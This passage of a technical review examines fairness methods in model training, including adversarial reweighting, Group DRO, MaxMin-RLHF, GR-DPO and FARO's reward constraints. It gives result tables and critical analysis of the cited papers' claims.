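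Random clusters account for more than two thirds of the improvement in F1 and more than half of the improvement in the F1 gap. They contain no information about patients, but they may help by changing the balance between datasets. With only a data-source temperature, a dataset with N prompts contributes a total of √N/r̄ to the update. Splitting it into k equal random clusters adds a second temperature of √(N/k) × r̄, and the total becomes √k/r̄², which doesn't depend on N. With equal mean rewards and the same k, CheXpert's contribution would fall from about five times that of HAM10000 to the same level. Since the overall F1 counts every dataset equally, this change alone could raise it.

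The run without clusters may not have worked this way. Dai and colleagues describe it both as k = 1 and as weighting by data source only. These descriptions conflict because, under their formula, a single cluster would still have its own temperature. If the program applied that second temperature, splitting the cluster at random would change the weights much less, and most of the improvement could be noise.

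The .0095 difference in F1 gap between random and reward-based clusters could also be noise, since it is less than half the standard deviation across runs for EQPO-ND on MedGemma-4B.

A separate ablation varied the upper limit on k, but its main comparison is misleading. The results listed for a limit of ten are identical to those of ordinary EQPO with demographic labels, while the results for k = 1 are those of the run without labels or clusters. The narrower F1 gap at a limit of ten (.0526, against .0924 for k = 1) therefore reflects the labels as well as any clustering. Raising the limit to 20 gave an F1 gap of .0662. Dai and colleagues conclude that a high limit does no harm, because the elbow method picks a smaller number anyway. But if the labels already determined most of the groups, the limit should hardly matter, and the change from .0526 to .0662 roughly indicates the noise between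 runs.

### Scanners, hospitals and wrong labels

Dai and colleagues acknowledge that the clusters may correspond to scanner type or hospital instead of demographic groups, and suggest studies across several institutions to find out. VinDr-Mammo, for example, comes from two hospitals in Vietnam. If one had older equipment, its images might be harder to read and fall into the low-reward cluster. Extra training on those images might well help that hospital's patients, but it wouldn't show that the method had narrowed an age gap.

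Clustering by reward groups mislabelled images with very hard cases, because both earn few rewards, and gives the whole cluster a large weight. This makes wrong labels a more serious problem than they are with demographic groups, which usually mix mislabelled images with correctly labelled ones.

### Adversarially reweighted learning

The method that Lahoti and colleagues developed, *adversarially reweighted learning*, uses information about the person as well as the model's errors. It trains two models in alternation. The learner makes the predictions. The adversary receives each person's features and correct label, and gives a score f between 0 and 1. With n people, the weight of person i is

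1 + n × fᵢ / (f₁ + … + fₙ).

Training adjusts the learner to reduce its weighted loss and the adversary to increase it, so the adversary learns to give high scores to the kinds of people for whom the learner makes large errors. The added 1 keeps every person's weight above zero.

The adversary calculates its scores from the features and labels, so it can only single out errors that follow a recognisable pattern, which Lahoti and colleagues call *computationally identifiable* errors. A simple adversary can't easily pick out scattered mistakes caused by wrong labels, and a linear one worked best in their experiments. The method aims to improve performance for the worst-off group rather than close gaps between groups.

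The method was tested on three datasets, with race and sex hidden during training and used only for evaluation. A linear model was also trained to predict race and sex from the remaining information. The AUC scores are averages over ten runs.

| Dataset | Worst group's AUC, ordinary training | Worst group's AUC, adversarial weights | Accuracy of predicting race | Accuracy of predicting sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
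| Adult (income) | .867 | .881 | .90 | .84 |
| LSAC (law school admission) | .790 | .798 | .94 | .58 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | .674 | .658 | .61 | .78 |

The method helped on the two datasets where race was easiest to predict. Lahoti and colleagues take this as support for their hypothesis, but they used only three datasets, and the labels in one of them, COMPAS, are known to be noisy. The prediction accuracies are also hard to interpret, because when most people belong to one group, always guessing that group gives high accuracy.

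Average AUC also rose by about one percentage point on Adult and LSAC. On both datasets, the method did better for the worst group than weighting each person by the inverse of their group's share of the data, which requires the true demographic labels. On LSAC, the inverse weights gave the worst group an AUC of .772, lower than ordinary training did. A group's size can therefore be a poor guide to how much extra weight it needs.

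EQPO-ND's clustering doesn't use the image or the patient's other details, so it can't show whether the policy's failures follow a recognisable pattern. It is closer to weighting prompts by difficulty, which some distributionally robust methods do explicitly.

### What these methods can promise

These methods help a demographic group to the extent that its members are over-represented among the cases that get extra weight. Suppose older patients supply 20% of the prompts, and 30% of their prompts are hard, compared with 10% for younger patients. Older patients then supply 43% of the hard prompts and 16% of the easy ones. If a method gives the hard prompts half of the update, older patients' share of the update rises from 20% to about 30%. If hard prompts are equally common in both groups, that share stays at 20%, however well the clustering works. Lahoti and colleagues likewise say they cannot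 promise anything for a group whose membership is not reflected in the features or labels.

A developer also can't tell which of these situations applies without knowing who belongs to which group. Both papers used true labels for evaluation, but a hospital might not have them. Such a hospital could ask a sample of patients for their demographic details and use these only for testing. *Beyond Internal Data* instead combines internal records with separate public data that include demographics. The two sources don't determine exactly how the model performs for each group, but the method calculates the full range of performance consistent with both.

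## Training for the worst-off group

EQPO computes each group's weight from a fixed formula. A *worst-group objective*, also called a max-min objective, instead adjusts the weights during training to improve the result of whichever group is currently doing worst. Lahoti and colleagues use an adversary for the same purpose, without demographic labels. When labels are available, most methods build on earlier research on image and text classifiers.

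### Group DRO

Ordinary training minimizes the average loss over all examples. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, instead minimized the loss of the worst group,

max over groups g of L_g,

where L_g is the average loss on group g. This is group distributionally robust optimization, or Group DRO. The name reflects the fact that no mixture of the groups can have a higher average loss than the worst group, so a model with a low worst-group loss is also safe against changes in the mixture.

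Training is a game in which an adversary chooses weights q_g that add up to 1 to maximize the sum Σ q_g × L_g, while the model is trained to minimize it. The adversary's best choice is to put all the weight on the worst group, so the game has the same solution as the formula above. The algorithm moves towards that choice gradually. At each step, it multiplies a group's weight by e^(η × loss), where η is the step size, rescales the weights to add up to 1, and trains the model on the weighted loss. Sagawa and colleagues found that an earlier algorithm, which picked the worst group at every step, was unstable in some settings.

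Group DRO was tested on three datasets, each with a misleading pattern. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the task was to tell blond hair from dark hair, and only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images showed blond men. A model can therefore do well on average by associating blond hair with women. In Waterbirds, most waterbirds appear against a water background. In MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, words such as "never" usually signal a contradiction. The table compares ordinary training, fixed weights inversely proportional to group size, and Group DRO.

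| Dataset | Worst group: ordinary | Inverse size | Group DRO | Average: ordinary | Inverse size | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% | 97.0% | 95.1% | 93.5% |
| CelebA | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% | 94.9% | 92.9% | 92.9% |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% | 82.8% | 81.2% | 81.4% |

Group DRO raised the worst group's accuracy by 11 to 41 points and lowered the average by 1.4 to 3.5 points. Fixed group weights came close to group DRO on two datasets but did worse than ordinary training on MultiNLI, apparently because they overemphasized the rare group.

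It may be impossible to match Group DRO by choosing better fixed weights. If the loss is convex (bowl-shaped, with no separate valleys), some set of fixed weights leads to the Group DRO solution, though finding those weights means solving the same problem. But neural networks don't have convex losses. Suppose one model has a loss of .6 on each of two groups, a second has losses of 0 and 1, and a third has losses of 1 and 0. The first is best for the worst-off group, but no fixed weights favor it, because its weighted loss is always .6 and one of the other two always has a weighted loss of .5 or less. Sagawa and colleagues give a counterexample of this kind.

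Group DRO also needs training losses that still differ between groups. Large networks can fit every training example, which brings every group's training loss close to zero and leaves no group with a clearly higher loss for the adversary to upweight, even if test accuracy is very uneven. With default settings on CelebA, the worst group's accuracy was 41.1% with either ordinary training or Group DRO. With early stopping, it was 25.0% with ordinary training and 88.3% with Group DRO. Reinforcement-learning fine-tuning could have the same problem if a policy answers nearly every training prompt correctly, because the training rewards would no longer show which patients it will fail later.

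### One reward for conflicting preferences

Every image in those datasets has a correct label, but people can want different responses from a language model. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) applies the worst-group objective to these differing preferences. It begins with a theorem about training a single reward model on everyone's comparisons.

The theorem concerns a group's *alignment gap*. This is the penalized reward of a policy trained for that group alone, minus the penalized reward of the policy trained on the shared reward model, both scored by the group's own preferences. The theorem states that

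alignment gap ≥ C × ε × (1 − share of the group) / β²,

where ε measures how much the group's preferences differ from those of others, β is the strength of the KL penalty, and C depends on the reward model and the policy. With two groups that supply 80% and 20% of the feedback, the lower bound is four times as large for the minority. (The paper's outline of the proof suggests squaring the product of ε and the bracket. The bound would then be smaller, but sixteen times as large for the minority.)

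Chakraborty and colleagues call this an impossibility result. But if two groups have different ideal policies, no single policy can match both, so a policy trained with the worst-group objective also has alignment gaps. The objective affects the size of each group's gap.

The method, MaxMin-RLHF, has two stages. The first learns one reward model per group by *expectation-maximization*. The program starts with several reward models, assigns each annotator to the model that best predicts that person's choices, retrains each model on its own annotators, and repeats until the assignments settle. This requires knowing which comparisons came from the same person, but no demographic details. The second stage trains the policy to maximize

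min over groups u of J_u − β × KL(π ‖ π₀),

where J_u is the average reward according to group u's model. At each step the program finds the group with the lowest average reward and updates the policy on that group's reward alone. This is the abrupt choice that Sagawa and colleagues replaced with gradual weights.

In a small test with GPT-2, 80% of the comparisons favoured positive film reviews and 20% favoured short ones. Training with a single reward model produced positive but long reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short. A review can satisfy both groups, so the test shows only that MaxMin-RLHF can meet a minority's preference when it doesn't conflict with the majority's.

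The larger test used Tulu2-7B, with GPT-4 simulating annotators who had different tastes. For one pair of groups, the table shows the single reward model's accuracy and how often GPT-4 preferred the trained policy's responses to the original model's.

| Training | Reward accuracy, majority | Reward accuracy, minority | Win rate, majority | Win rate, minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward, 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 56.0% | 52.0% |
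| Single reward, 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 57.8% | 44.0% |
| Single reward, 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 54.8% | 48.0% |
| Single reward, 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 55.1% | 45.1% |
| MaxMin-RLHF | – | – | 57.5% | 60.0% |

Even when the majority outnumbered the minority by only two to one, the reward model mispredicted the minority's choices more than half the time. The evidence that MaxMin-RLHF helps is weaker. Its run appears to have used equal numbers of annotators from each group, so the fair comparison is with the baseline at a 1:1 ratio. Across three pairs of groups, MaxMin-RLHF had a higher win rate than that baseline for all six groups, by 0.8 to 8.0 points. Each win rate comes from 50 prompts, so its standard error is about 7 points.

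*SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) found that MaxMin-RLHF served the minority worse as its share of the data shrank. A group with few comparisons gets an inaccurate reward model, so training a policy on that model does little to help the group. The paper proposes learning traits that the groups share, so that the minority's reward model also benefits from the majority's data.

Training for the worst-off group is not yet routine practice. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists MaxMin-RLHF among several alternatives to a pooled reward and notes that some of this work exists only as preprints. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) again finds that averaging preferences underserves minority groups, but leaves testing on preference data from deployed systems to future work.

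### GR-DPO

GR-DPO, which Ramesh and colleagues also published in 2024, needs no reward models. It minimizes the DPO loss of the worst group, using an algorithm close to that of Group DRO. Each step draws one comparison at random from the whole dataset. If the comparison has a loss of ℓ and comes from group g, which supplied N_g of the N comparisons, the algorithm multiplies that group's weight α_g by

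e^(η × (N/N_g) × ℓ)

and rescales all the weights to add up to 1. It then updates the policy on that comparison, multiplying the update by α_g × N/N_g. The factor N/N_g makes up for how rarely the algorithm draws from a small group.

Suppose two equal-sized groups start with weights of .5 each and have losses of .9 and .5. The step size is .5, and N/N_g is 2 because each group supplies half the data. A comparison from each group multiplies the first weight by e^0.9, or 2.46, and the second by e^0.5, or 1.65. After rescaling, the weights are about .60 and .40.

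The order of the draws temporarily affects the weights. If the first comparison comes from the better-off group, that group's weight rises to .62 before the second draw corrects it. A small step size reduces these swings. The updates also accumulate, so if the losses stay the same, ten comparisons from each group move the weights to about .98 for the worse-off group and .02 for the better-off group.

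Ramesh and colleagues prove that the expected worst-group loss approaches its minimum at a rate of 1/√T, where T is the number of steps, so halving the gap takes four times as many steps. The proof applies to the average of the policies from all the steps and assumes a convex loss, which holds if developers train only the last layer of the model. The number of steps needed to guarantee a given gap is also inversely proportional to the smallest group's share of the data. With two groups, it is 50 times larger if one group supplies 1% of the data than if each supplies half.

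They also show that if the prompt names the group and the policy is flexible enough, the ordinary and worst-group versions of the penalized reward objective have the same best policy, because the policy can give each group its own preferred responses. The worst-group objective therefore matters when limited data, training time or capacity prevents the policy from fitting every group.

Simulations with two groups and 300 comparisons tested the effects of group size and difficulty separately. When the groups differed only in size, weighting comparisons by inverse group size did almost as well as GR-DPO. When the groups were the same size but one was harder to learn, inverse-size weights had no effect, while GR-DPO lowered the worst group's loss.

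### Opinions in five countries

To test on real opinions, Ramesh and colleagues used GlobalOpinionQA, a set of 2,554 survey questions with the share of people in each country who chose each answer. They fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a model with about two billion parameters, on data from Nigeria (572 questions), Egypt (570), India (376), China (309) and Japan (712). Each prompt named the country. The preferred response was that country's most popular answer, and the rejected response was another answer chosen at random.

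This experiment used GR-IPO rather than GR-DPO. GR-IPO is the worst-group form of *identity preference optimization* (IPO), which replaces the DPO loss with a squared loss to discourage overconfident policies. Averaged over five runs, GR-IPO had a lower worst-group loss and a higher worst-group accuracy than IPO, and its losses differed less between countries. The paper shows these results in graphs, without a table of exact figures.

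The test sets contained only a tenth of the data, or about 31 questions for China and 71 for Japan. If accuracy is around 70%, the standard error for China is about 8 percentage points. The method also treats each country as having one opinion, so people who disagree with the most popular answer in their own country gain nothing.

GR-IPO gave more weight to groups 2 and 5, which were the worst served before this stage of training. If the groups are numbered in the order the paper lists the countries, these are Egypt and Japan. Japan had the most data of the five countries, so weights based on size alone would have reduced its influence.

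### Difficulty bins in reasoning training

Researchers have since applied Group DRO to mathematical reasoning, grouping prompts instead of people. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (Panaganti, Liang and colleagues, 2026) sorts prompts into ten bins by their recent *pass@8*, the chance that at least one of eight rollouts is correct. A prompt moves to another bin as the policy gets better or worse at solving it.

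One study tested two changes to GRPO separately. Prompt reweighting multiplies the advantages in each bin of prompts by a weight that grows exponentially with the bin's recent average loss. Rollout reallocation keeps the average at four rollouts per prompt but gives some bins more and others fewer, on the reasoning that extra rollouts help most where the updates are noisiest. The overall update is least noisy when the number of rollouts per prompt in each bin is proportional to √v, where v is the variance of a single rollout's contribution in that bin.

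After training on about 14,000 mathematics problems, the models had these pass@8 scores:

| Model | GRPO | Prompt reweighting | Rollout reallocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 50.74% | 55.68% | 56.14% |
| Qwen3-4B | 56.31% | 63.70% | 62.27% |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.04% | 67.60% | 67.75% |

The largest relative gains were 13.13% (7.4 percentage points) for prompt reweighting and 10.64% (5.4 points) for rollout reallocation. The scores come from the best checkpoint of each run.

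These results do not show a gain for any demographic group, because the data contain no demographic information and the table reports pass@8 as an average over test problems. Bin membership also changes during training, since a prompt leaves the lowest bin when the policy starts to solve it. As with EQPO-ND's clusters, extra weight on hard prompts favours a demographic group only if that group's prompts are harder than average.

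Prompt reweighting may not follow a worst-group objective closely. The formula scores each bin by its GRPO loss, which Fontana and colleagues showed is a poor measure of progress. Later in training, the largest weights went to bins 6 to 8 on a scale from 0 to 9, where the policy usually found at least one correct answer. This does not prioritize the lowest, worst-off bin, but it may help learning because most prompts there provide no learning signal.

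### The cost to other groups

A worst-group objective can improve even when the worst-off group gains very little and another group loses a lot. Suppose two groups of equal size have F1 scores of .80 and .40. A change to .60 and .41 counts as an improvement, although the average falls from .60 to .505. Unlike a gap measure, the objective never rewards lowering the better-off group's score without raising the worst-off group's.

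Ramesh and colleagues suggest blending the two aims:

(1 − χ) × (weighted average of the group losses) + χ × (loss of the worst group),

where χ runs from 0 to 1. This amounts to limiting the adversary. With two groups that count equally in the average and χ = .5, each group's weight stays between .25 and .75. They leave the choice of χ to future work.

In the image and text experiments, average accuracy fell only modestly. Results for opinions are less encouraging. *APPA* (2026) compared several ways of combining groups' rewards on GlobalOpinionQA, including taking the minimum and using adaptive weights. Taking the minimum made results fairly even across groups, but both the worst-off group's alignment score and the average were lower than with adaptive weights.

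### Groups that capture the weights

A group may have the highest loss for reasons that training can't change. If 20% of a group's preference labels are wrong at random, even a policy that predicts the correct probabilities has an average DPO loss of

−.8 × log .8 − .2 × log .2 = .50.

Suppose noisy labels keep one group's loss from falling below .5, while a group with clean labels has a loss of .1. The adversary would keep moving weight to the noisy group long after the policy had learned everything it could from it, and the clean group's loss could rise to .5 before the adversary shifted weight to it. Disagreement within a group has the same effect as noisy labels.

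In GRPO, a prompt gives no gradient when all its sampled responses receive the same reward. An algorithm that ranks groups by average reward might put nearly all the weight on a group made up entirely of such prompts, which would slow training for the other groups.

Panaganti and colleagues reduce these risks by averaging each group's loss over time, capping its weight, and mixing in some uniform weight. On a separate set of mathematics problems, an adversary without this smoothing concentrated on about 12 groups, while theirs spread its weight over about 24. Worst-group accuracy was 37.7% without the smoothing and 39.6% with it, compared with 33.9% for GRPO. These safeguards limit the influence of a noisy group, but they don't distinguish noisy groups from those that training has neglected.

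Reward models add a problem of scale. Reward scores have no natural zero, so one group's model may give lower scores to every response than another's. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, point out that a max-min policy then depends almost entirely on that group. They subtract from each reward the quantity

β × log(average of e^(r/β) over the reference model's responses),

which is the highest penalized reward that any policy could earn for that prompt under that reward model. The objective then compares how far each group is from its own best result instead of comparing raw scores. This also helps with groups whose attainable reward is low, provided their reward models are accurate.

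Mixing Preference Optimization (MPO) trains a separate policy for each preference and combines them by multiplying their probabilities, each raised to a power that the algorithm learns. The experiments used Qwen2.5-7B and three goals: helpfulness, harmlessness and humor. With β = .5, the lowest of the three win rates against the original model was 53.1% for MPO, 50.0% for averaging the parameters of the three single-goal models, 47.6% for the model trained only to be helpful, and 46.1% for MaxMin-RLHF. With β = .1, the minimum was 46.3% for MPO and 44.6% for MaxMin-RLHF. The goals are not groups of people, but the results show that training with a max-min objective doesn't guarantee a higher minimum.

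### Choosing the groups

A worst-group objective protects only the groups the developer lists. If the list contains age groups and sexes separately, a policy can do badly for women over 75 while doing reasonably well overall for women and for people over 75. Listing every combination makes the groups smaller and their measured losses noisier.

MaxMin-RLHF partly avoids this by grouping annotators according to their choices. In the Tulu2-7B experiment, it placed all 60 training annotators in the right group after four rounds. But these annotators were simulated, each following one of two written descriptions, and the researchers set the number of groups to two.

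In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) object to sorting annotators into either predefined or clustered groups, because people's preferences depend on context and people who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply. They propose learning a small set of weighted reward models without assigning anyone to a group. If 30% of annotators prefer response A to response B, reward models with 30% of the total weight should score A above B. They prove that the number of reward models needed is at most proportional to 1/ε, where ε is the permitted average squared error in these percentages.

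The developer then trains a separate policy with each reward model and can show users several responses, let them choose a policy, or pick a policy at random according to the weights. This represents each view in proportion to how common it is. It doesn't give priority to the worst-off, and a view held by 2% of people might get 2% of the responses or, in a small set, none.

### Adaptive weights and fixed formulas

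EQPO's weights also change during training, but they depend only on the current batch. Suppose the losses of .9 and .5 in the GR-DPO example correspond to mean rewards of .1 and .5. For two groups of equal size, EQPO immediately sets the weights to .83 and .17 and keeps them there while the rewards stay the same. The worst-group algorithm starts at .60 and .40, reaches .83 and .17 after four comparisons from each group, and continues towards 1 and 0.

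When the first group catches up, EQPO returns to equal weights in the next batch. The worst-group algorithm keeps its accumulated weights until the second group has the higher loss, and then takes time to reverse them. This makes it slower to react to a single noisy batch, but it can overshoot.

The two approaches also treat group size differently. EQPO gives a small group extra weight even if the policy already serves it best, as with the Hispanic patients in the glaucoma study. A worst-group algorithm shifts weight away from such a group. Size can still be useful, though, because a model's loss on new cases from a small group is often higher than its training loss on that group. Sagawa and colleagues added C/√n to each group's training loss, where n is the group's size and C is a constant. On Waterbirds, this raised the worst group's test accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy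 fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

Inverse-size weights failed on MultiNLI, which is a reason for caution about weights based on group size alone. EQPO uses rewards as well as size, so that result doesn't settle how it compares with Group DRO.

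## Fairness constraints and bias scores in the reward

A reward model trained on human comparisons may already favour some groups, and group weights and worst-group objectives do not correct this. Other methods constrain the reward model while it learns from the comparisons, or include a score in the reward for how biased each response is.

### Average scores for eight disciplines

In *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All*, Song, Yao and colleagues (2025) tested eight reward models on the abstracts of arXiv papers, using 2,000 papers from each of eight disciplines, including physics, economics and quantitative biology. Each prompt gave a paper's title and asked for an abstract, and the response was the paper's actual abstract. Song and colleagues treat the disciplines as occupational groups and reason that a fair reward model should give expert-written abstracts the same average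 score in all eight.

For every model, at least 23 of the 28 pairs of disciplines had significantly different average scores. With 16,000 abstracts, however, even small differences are significant. Based on the published test statistics, discipline accounts for about 3% of the variance in scores for ArmoRM-Llama3-8B, the model with the smallest differences, and about 18% for the model with the largest. The pattern was often similar across models. The averages of five of the other seven models correlated at .82 or more with those of Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, but the averages of the remaining two correlated negatively.

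A lower average score for economics abstracts doesn't mean that economists will get a worse policy, because the lower average could come from the prompts and have no effect on what the policy learns. Bradley–Terry training depends only on the gap between two scores, not on their absolute values (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, 2026). Adding 5 to the score of every response to an economics prompt would change neither the training loss nor the GRPO advantages.

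They would matter for MaxMin-RLHF and EQPO, which compare average rewards between groups and could direct extra training to economists for no good reason.

Song and colleagues also divide the largest gap between disciplines by the average score, to compare models that use different scales. One result is −111.52% and the others range from 9.78% to 262.89%, because the zero point is arbitrary. For example, if two disciplines average 1 and 3, the gap is 100% of the mean, but adding 8 to every score reduces it to 20%. On this measure, the two models that rank highest on RewardBench, a test of reward models, look the fairest. But one of them, Nemotron, has the second-largest differences by the original test statistic, which doesn't depend on the zero point. Among the other seven models, the higher-ranked ones tended to have smaller differences.

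### Agreement with people's choices

A better test is whether a reward model ranks responses to the same prompt as members of a group would. *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally* (Li, Fang et al., 2025) applies this test to nine reward models with two to 27 billion parameters. It uses PRISM, a dataset in which more than 1,500 people from around the world rated language model responses and gave their demographic details. For each group, the paper calculates how often the reward model and the person preferred the same response. The table gives the difference between the groups with the highest and lowest agreement.

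| Attribute | Agreement gap, range over nine models | Models with a significant difference |
|---|---|---|
| Religion | 7.8 to 16.1 points | 8 |
| English proficiency | 4.2 to 11.1 | 4 |
| Ethnicity | 3.5 to 8.4 | 9 |
| Location | 2.7 to 8.1 | 8 |
| Age | 1.0 to 5.4 | 8 |
| Gender | 0.8 to 5.6 | 4 |

The size of a gap is a poor guide to its statistical significance. Gaps by English proficiency were mostly wider than gaps by ethnicity but less often significant, which suggests that some proficiency groups are small. For one model, a gap of 10.1 points between religions was not significant (p = .22). The tests may also overstate significance because they treat comparisons as independent, even though one person's ranking of four responses produces six comparisons.

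Adding a constant to the scores of all responses to a prompt can't affect these results, but the prompts can matter because each participant wrote their own. A group's choices would be harder to predict if its questions drew responses of nearly equal quality, or if its members disagreed with one another. The study therefore shows that reward models predict some groups' choices less well, but not how much of this comes from skewed training data.

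Li and colleagues also had language models such as GPT-4o answer controversial questions in the voice of each group, and scored the answers. Answers in a non-binary person's voice averaged −6.02, compared with −5.57 for a man's and −5.47 for a woman's. Non-religious answers averaged −6.33 and Buddhist ones −7.23. On the Bradley–Terry scale, a difference of .55, as between the woman's and the non-binary person's voice, means that the higher-scoring answer is predicted to be preferred 63% of the time. All groups answered the same questions, so different prompts can't explain these gaps, but the language models may imitate some groups less well than others.

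*Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) found that reward models differ in how closely they match people's opinions, but that the ranking of groups by how closely their opinions are matched is consistent between models.

### Equalizing scores after training

To reduce these differences, Li and colleagues fine-tuned two reward models with a method called FaRM. It takes pairs of answers in different groups' voices that had received very different scores and minimizes

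(1 − λ) × average of (score of answer 1 − score of answer 2)² + λ × (change in the model's parameters)².

The first term reduces the difference between the two scores, and the second keeps the model close to its original state. The average agreement gap over the nine attributes fell from 5.9 to 3.4 points for a model based on Gemma-2B and from 5.5 to 3.1 points for one based on Llama-3.2-3B.

Both models also became worse at ranking responses. Averaged over four tests (chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning), the Gemma model's score fell from 65.4 to 60.8 and the Llama model's from 90.9 to 82.3. The narrower gaps are therefore hard to interpret. A reward model that ranks responses at random agrees with every group half the time and has no gap, so a loss of accuracy is likely to narrow the gap somewhat by lowering agreement with well-served groups. Li and colleagues write that agreement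 rose for poorly served groups and sometimes fell for well-served ones, but their main results don't give the agreement rate for each group.

Keeping groups' preferences separate, rather than forcing their scores closer together, may avoid this loss. In a controlled test without noisy labels, *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* separated different kinds of preference when training the reward. Overall accuracy rose from 46.9% to 67.9%, and the gap between the best- and worst-served groups fell from 15.9 to 9.6 points.

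### FARO's three constraints

Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, build fairness into the first training of the reward model. Their method, FARO, treats ranking a pair of responses as a yes-or-no classification task. For each comparison, the reward model implies a probability

p = σ(score of the preferred response − score of the rejected response),

with σ as in the DPO formula. The model ranks the pair correctly if p is above .5. Each comparison also has a sensitive attribute, such as gender, that should not affect the outcome, and an unrestricted attribute, such as age, that may. A developer then chooses one of three constraints:

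- *Demographic parity*: the average of p must be nearly the same in every group.
- *Equalized odds*: the average of p must be nearly the same in every group among the pairs that the model ranks correctly, and likewise among the pairs that it ranks wrongly.
- *Counterfactual fairness*: the average of p must be nearly the same in every group at each level of the unrestricted attribute, for example for men and women of the same age.

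FARO uses these names differently from their standard definitions. Its demographic parity compares groups by agreement with human choices instead of by their shares of favourable predictions, so it is closer to equal accuracy. Counterfactual fairness normally requires that a prediction stay the same if the same person belonged to another group, and checking this takes assumptions about cause and effect. FARO's version is demographic parity within subgroups.

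Equalized odds normally compares error rates between groups, but FARO's version compares the model's confidence between groups, separately for pairs it ranks correctly and pairs it ranks wrongly. Suppose p is .8 for every correctly ranked pair and .3 for every wrongly ranked one. If the model ranks 90% of pairs correctly for men and 60% for women, it satisfies the constraint perfectly despite an accuracy gap of 30 points. The demographic parity constraint would detect a difference, because the average p is .75 for men and .60 for women.

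That constraint also has a drawback when one group's members disagree more with one another. Suppose groups A and B answer different prompts, each with a detailed and a short response. Group A's comparisons are evenly split, so its average p is .5 whatever the scores are. In group B, 80% prefer the detailed response. An ordinary reward model learns this preference and has an average p of .8 × .8 + .2 × .2 = .68 for B. To lower B's average to .5 and match A's, the reward model has to give B's two responses equal scores. This doesn't help group A, and the reward model no longer reflects B's preference.

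### How FARO enforces a constraint

Counting correct rankings gives no useful gradient, because a small change in the scores usually doesn't change any rankings. FARO therefore applies its constraints to p, which changes smoothly. Choi and colleagues write that the gap in average p is an upper bound on the true violation. However, this gap can be small even when the gap in accuracy is large. If p is .51 for every pair in one group and .49 for every pair in another, the averages differ by .02 while the accuracies are 100% and 0%.

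Comparing every pair of groups takes a lot of computation when there are many groups. Three genders and three employment statuses make nine combined groups and 36 pairs. FARO *anchors* the constraints by choosing one reference group and comparing the other eight only with it. If each may differ from the reference by at most .05, two of them can differ from each other by at most .10.

Training then minimizes a *Lagrangian*, the ordinary loss plus a penalty for each violated constraint:

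loss + λ₁ × violation₁ + λ₂ × violation₂ + …

The multipliers λ start at zero. In each round, the algorithm trains the reward model with the current multipliers and then raises λ for each constraint the model still violates. With a tolerance of .05, a measured gap of .20 and a step size of 2, a multiplier rises by 2 × (.20 − .05) = .30 in one round. If the gap is below the tolerance, the multiplier falls, but never below zero.

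Choi and colleagues give a bound on the violation that remains. With probability at least 1 − δ, it is no more than

ρ + (a term proportional to R/√T) + (a term proportional to √(log(1/δ)/n)),

where ρ reflects how accurately the algorithm completes each round, R is the upper limit on the multipliers, T is the number of rounds, and n is the size of the smallest group. More computing time reduces the first two terms, but only more data from the smallest group reduces the third. For a 95% guarantee, the square root in that term is .17 with 100 comparisons and .017 with 10,000. Combining attributes therefore weakens the guarantee, because the combined groups are smaller.

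The proof also assumes convexity, which neural networks lack. The published algorithm starts each round from random parameters and averages the parameters from all rounds at the end. This is reasonable for a convex problem, but averaging the parameters of separately trained neural networks usually produces a poor model. The bound is therefore not guaranteed to hold for the language models in the experiments.

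### From reward to policy

A fair reward model is useful only if the policy trained on it is also fairer. Choi and colleagues state a theorem that, with the same reference model and KL penalty, a policy trained on a FARO reward is at most slightly less fair than one trained on an ordinary reward.

The proof doesn't establish that a smaller gap between groups in the reward must produce a smaller gap between groups in the policy, because the policy also depends on how the reference model already treats each group. The inference is based on the formula for the best policy under the KL penalty, in which a larger difference in reward between two responses produces a larger difference in their probabilities.

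The example with groups A and B shows how the theorem can fail. Suppose the reference model gives detailed responses to 80% of A's prompts and 50% of B's, and β = 1. The ordinary reward model scores A's two responses equally, so the policy still gives A detailed responses 80% of the time. For B, it scores the detailed response log 4 higher, which raises the odds of a detailed response from 1:1 to 4:1, or 80%, matching A's rate. With exact demographic parity, FARO removes B's preference from the reward, so the policy keeps the original 80% and 50%. These rates are less equal than under the ordinary reward, even though FARO's reward is fairer by its own measure.

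A separate result limits how much fine-tuning can increase unfairness:

disparity of the policy ≤ disparity of the reference model + √(2 × KL divergence).

With a KL divergence of .02, the bound allows the disparity to grow by up to .20. With a divergence of .5, it allows an increase of 1, the largest possible, so the bound is useful only when training changes the policy very little.

The theory also predicts a trade-off that depends on β. With a strong KL penalty, the policy keeps both the abilities and the biases of the reference model, while a weak penalty lets it follow the fair reward further at some risk to its abilities. Choi and colleagues prove that a set of best trade-offs exists, but their proof doesn't show how much accuracy a model will lose for a given gain in fairness.

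### FARO's results

The first experiment involved no language model and used ACSEmployment, census survey data for predicting whether a person has a job. The baselines were an ordinary classifier and a version of it made fairer by post-processing.

| Measure | Ordinary | Post-processed | FARO, demographic parity | FARO, equalized odds | FARO, counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | .877 ± .019 | .879 ± .014 | .889 ± .013 | .884 ± .019 | .884 ± .016 |
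| Demographic parity gap | .037 ± .026 | .026 ± .021 | .007 ± .005 | .012 ± .010 | .018 ± .010 |
| Equalized odds gap | .112 ± .132 | .109 ± .105 | .111 ± .071 | .073 ± .037 | .105 ± .066 |
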